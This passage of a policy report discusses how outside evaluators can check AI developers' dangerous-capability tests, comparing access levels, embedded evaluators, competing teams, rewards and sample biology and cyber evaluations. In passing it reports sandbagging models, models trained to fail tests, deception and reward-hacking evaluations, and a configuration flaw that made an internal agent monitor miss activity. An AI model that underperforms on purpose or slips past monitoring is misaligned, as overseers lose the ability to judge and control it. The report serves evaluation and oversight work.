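Evaluators already do parts of this. OpenAI had a panel of biologists work through their own scenarios with helpful-only models, then rate how much the models would help a novice. OpenAI used these ratings as part of its assessment of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw reasoning.

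Retraining exposed the sandbagger Cedar in the auditing game, but permission to retrain a model is harder to get than access to a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues class access to a helpful-only model as black-box, retraining on the evaluators' own data as grey-box, and letting evaluators define the training objective as white-box.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. If evaluators estimate that chance from 100 attempts, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. If the developer shows them the probabilities the model assigns to each option, they can read the figure directly from one attempt. This works less well when the model reasons at length before answering, because its reasoning varies between attempts.

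Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new harnesses or rerun failed tests, but that during a 20-business-day test the developer may change the model so much that the released version differs from the tested one. The evaluators would then need a few days at the end to rerun their best setup on the final version.

Full outside elicitation can also fail because the outsiders aren't skilled enough. A team that retrains an unfamiliar model badly may damage it and then report a score that is too low. Checking the retrained model on ordinary benchmarks would catch the worst cases. Wallace and colleagues ran this check after training gpt-oss to stop refusing.

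The developer's main worry is security. A helpful-only model would assist a malicious evaluator, and the evaluators' training data and attack methods would be useful to criminals if they leaked. Retraining the model through an interface keeps the weights on the developer's servers, but the developer can then see the training examples, so the evaluators shouldn't train on held-out questions.

### Evaluators inside the company

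Evaluators with employee-like access could find out whether the developer's staff tried a stronger setup and left it out of the report, or knew of one and never tried it. They could also check when the developer chose its threshold and what it knew about the model by then.

During its March visit to Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents and become much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The broken search tool in the biology evaluation is a similar fault in a capability test. Outsiders who see only the final score are unlikely to find it, but someone who can read the logs and talk to the engineers may find it in an afternoon.

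Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture would also act as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. If they do, they will know most of what they need to judge Anthropic's elicitation.

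Transluce's work at OpenAI comes closest to checking a developer's capability tests from within. Transluce is reviewing the scope and quality of the company's alignment evaluations, including how well they detect deception and reward hacking. A team could review biology or hacking tests in much the same way, asking whether the tasks fit the threat model, whether the harness was the best available, and which results the staff discarded.

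An embedded team can still lack the evidence it needs. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month pilot, which may have left Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

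Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators try to confirm or refute. In a capability test, the claim might be that no setup a novice could afford would raise the model's score on the biology questions to 50%. If the developer refused to show its records of the strongest setup, the evaluators could report that they could not confirm the claim. Charnock and colleagues would also have the developer give a specific reason for each refusal.

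Embedding takes a lot of staff time on both sides. The developer has to vet the visitors, equip them and answer their questions, and the few organisations that can do this work may have to take people off pre-release testing. Embedding can improve the developer's security, because visitors who work on site don't need credentials that a thief could use over the internet. But the evaluators can no longer count on held-out questions staying secret once someone opens them on a company laptop, so a different team should keep them.

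### Competing teams and rewards

Two teams could separately try to get the highest score they can from the same model, and the better result would count. Alternatively, a fund could pay outsiders who beat the developer's score. Nobody appears to have made either of these a formal rule for a dangerous capability evaluation.

CORE-Bench came close to the first one by accident, when the Princeton team accepted the much higher score that Claude Opus 4.5 got with a harness built around Claude Code. Under a formal rule, a developer that stopped testing early would risk the other team publicly showing how much it had missed.

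How much a second team adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each team misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time, with no false positives, and a reader initially sees a 50% chance that the model has the ability. After a low score from one team, the reader's estimate falls to about 23% (0.15 ÷ 0.65). If two teams both report low scores and their mistakes are independent, it falls to about 8% (0.045 ÷ 0.545).

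But the teams might both use Codex, read the same advice and test the same sandbagging model. If such shared causes make both teams miss the ability in 10% of cases, and their other mistakes are independent, both will miss it about 14% of the time instead of 9%. The reader's estimate then falls only to about 13%. A hacking firm and an AI developer would make a better pair than two developers because they would share fewer causes of failure.

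Taking the higher score also produces more false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 45% and two teams each test it on a different sample of 200 questions, each team has about an 8% chance of scoring it above 50% by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is about 15%. To avoid this, the evaluators can pick the better setup using one set of questions and take the official score from another set.

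Rewards would widen the search beyond two teams. If a developer had to pay outsiders $2,000 for every percentage point by which they beat its score, raising the biology result from 35% to 60% would earn them $50,000. The developer could avoid paying by testing properly in the first place. Outsiders who don't expect to work for the developer again would have little reason to go easy on it.

Few people could enter before a release, though, because the organisers would have to vet anyone who received a helpful-only model. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability if only three people tried for a weekend, so the organisers should publish how many entered and how long they worked. Rewards suit tests of hacking better than tests of biology, since a computer can confirm at once that an attack succeeded.

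### Which faults each arrangement covers

Weak elicitation, training the model to fail the test, a convenient threshold and a dependent evaluator can each make a result misleading.

| Arrangement | Weak elicitation | Training to the test | Convenient threshold | Dependent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer advice, outside testing | Partly | No | No | No |
| Outside review of the developer's elicitation | Partly | Partly, if reviewers see the training data | Only if reviewers see the threshold | No |
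| Full outside elicitation with retraining | Yes, given time and skill | Partly: retraining can restore a suppressed ability | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly: they can find unused setups | Partly: they can inspect training records | Partly: they can see when the company set it | No, and it may get worse |
| Two teams, higher score counts | Yes, unless both miss the same thing | No | No | Partly: one lenient team can't lower the result |
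| Rewards for beating the developer | Partly | No | No | Partly: entrants need no repeat invitation |
| Held-out suites | No | Mostly | No | No |

None of these ways of dividing the work reliably stops a developer from choosing a threshold that suits it. To prevent that, someone outside the developer has to set the threshold before testing starts. The evaluators' dependence on the developer needs a separate remedy, such as a common fund that chooses and pays them.

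### A biology evaluation that covers all four

For the invented biology evaluation, a government institute would write the threat model and set the 50% threshold, the number of attempts and the budget. Outside virologists would write 400 questions, and the evaluator would hold out 200 of them at random. None of this needs the finished model, so it wouldn't delay a release.

A common fund would then assign an outside team. The developer would give the team a helpful-only model, a guide to the best setup its own staff had found, and permission to retrain the model through an interface. The outsiders would spend a week getting the model to run properly and two weeks improving the setup, using only the 200 shared questions. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers would separately work on the same questions. In the fourth week, the outsiders would run both teams' final setups on the held-out questions,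 and the higher score would count. The model would be clearly below the threshold only if that score were about 43% or lower.

Four outsiders working for four weeks would spend 80 person-days. Four weeks is about half the time between a leading developer's releases. The developer could shorten the delay by providing a near-final version early, as OpenAI did for its own study of gpt-oss, and having only the last week's work repeated on the final model. That would add about a week to the release schedule.

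The developer reveals its elicitation methods to one vetted team but keeps its weights on its own servers. The evaluators give up 200 questions for good and risk exposing the other 200 when they run them on those servers. The developer couldn't use the second 200 to change a version it had already submitted, but it could train its next model on them. Until secure enclaves can handle the largest models, the evaluators would have to either trust the developer's promise not to keep logs or replace the second 200 for every release, which may be more work than the available virologists can manage.

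### A cyber evaluation that covers all four

A cyber evaluation could test whether a model can break into a simulated company network by itself, as in the AI Security Institute's The Last Ones. A government institute would again set the threshold, including how many attempts the attacker gets. That number depends heavily on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their retrained model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably get caught first.

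The developer and a specialist hacking firm chosen by the fund would each build a harness on practice networks. An outside evaluator would then run both harnesses on a private network that neither team had seen. The evaluator would need more than the ten attempts that testers often make, because a model that fails all ten could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 10% would take 29 straight failures.

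The computing is affordable. In the AI Security Institute's study with Irregular, runs of up to 50 million tokens always cost less than $60, so runs of 100 million tokens should cost less than about $120 if the price rises in proportion. If each of the two teams made 50 practice runs and the evaluator then ran each harness 30 times, the 160 runs would cost less than $20,000. The work might take three weeks, and the evaluator would have to build the private network well before it began.

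This test is harder to keep secret than the biology test. The model has to read whatever the simulated network sends back, so a developer that kept logs could map most of the network after a few runs. The evaluator could change the layout and the software flaws for each new model, which should take less work than building a new test. The hacking firm's harness also needs protection, because it is a working attack tool. The evaluator can publish the score and the budget immediately, but should withhold the harness until the developer's safeguards can stop it.
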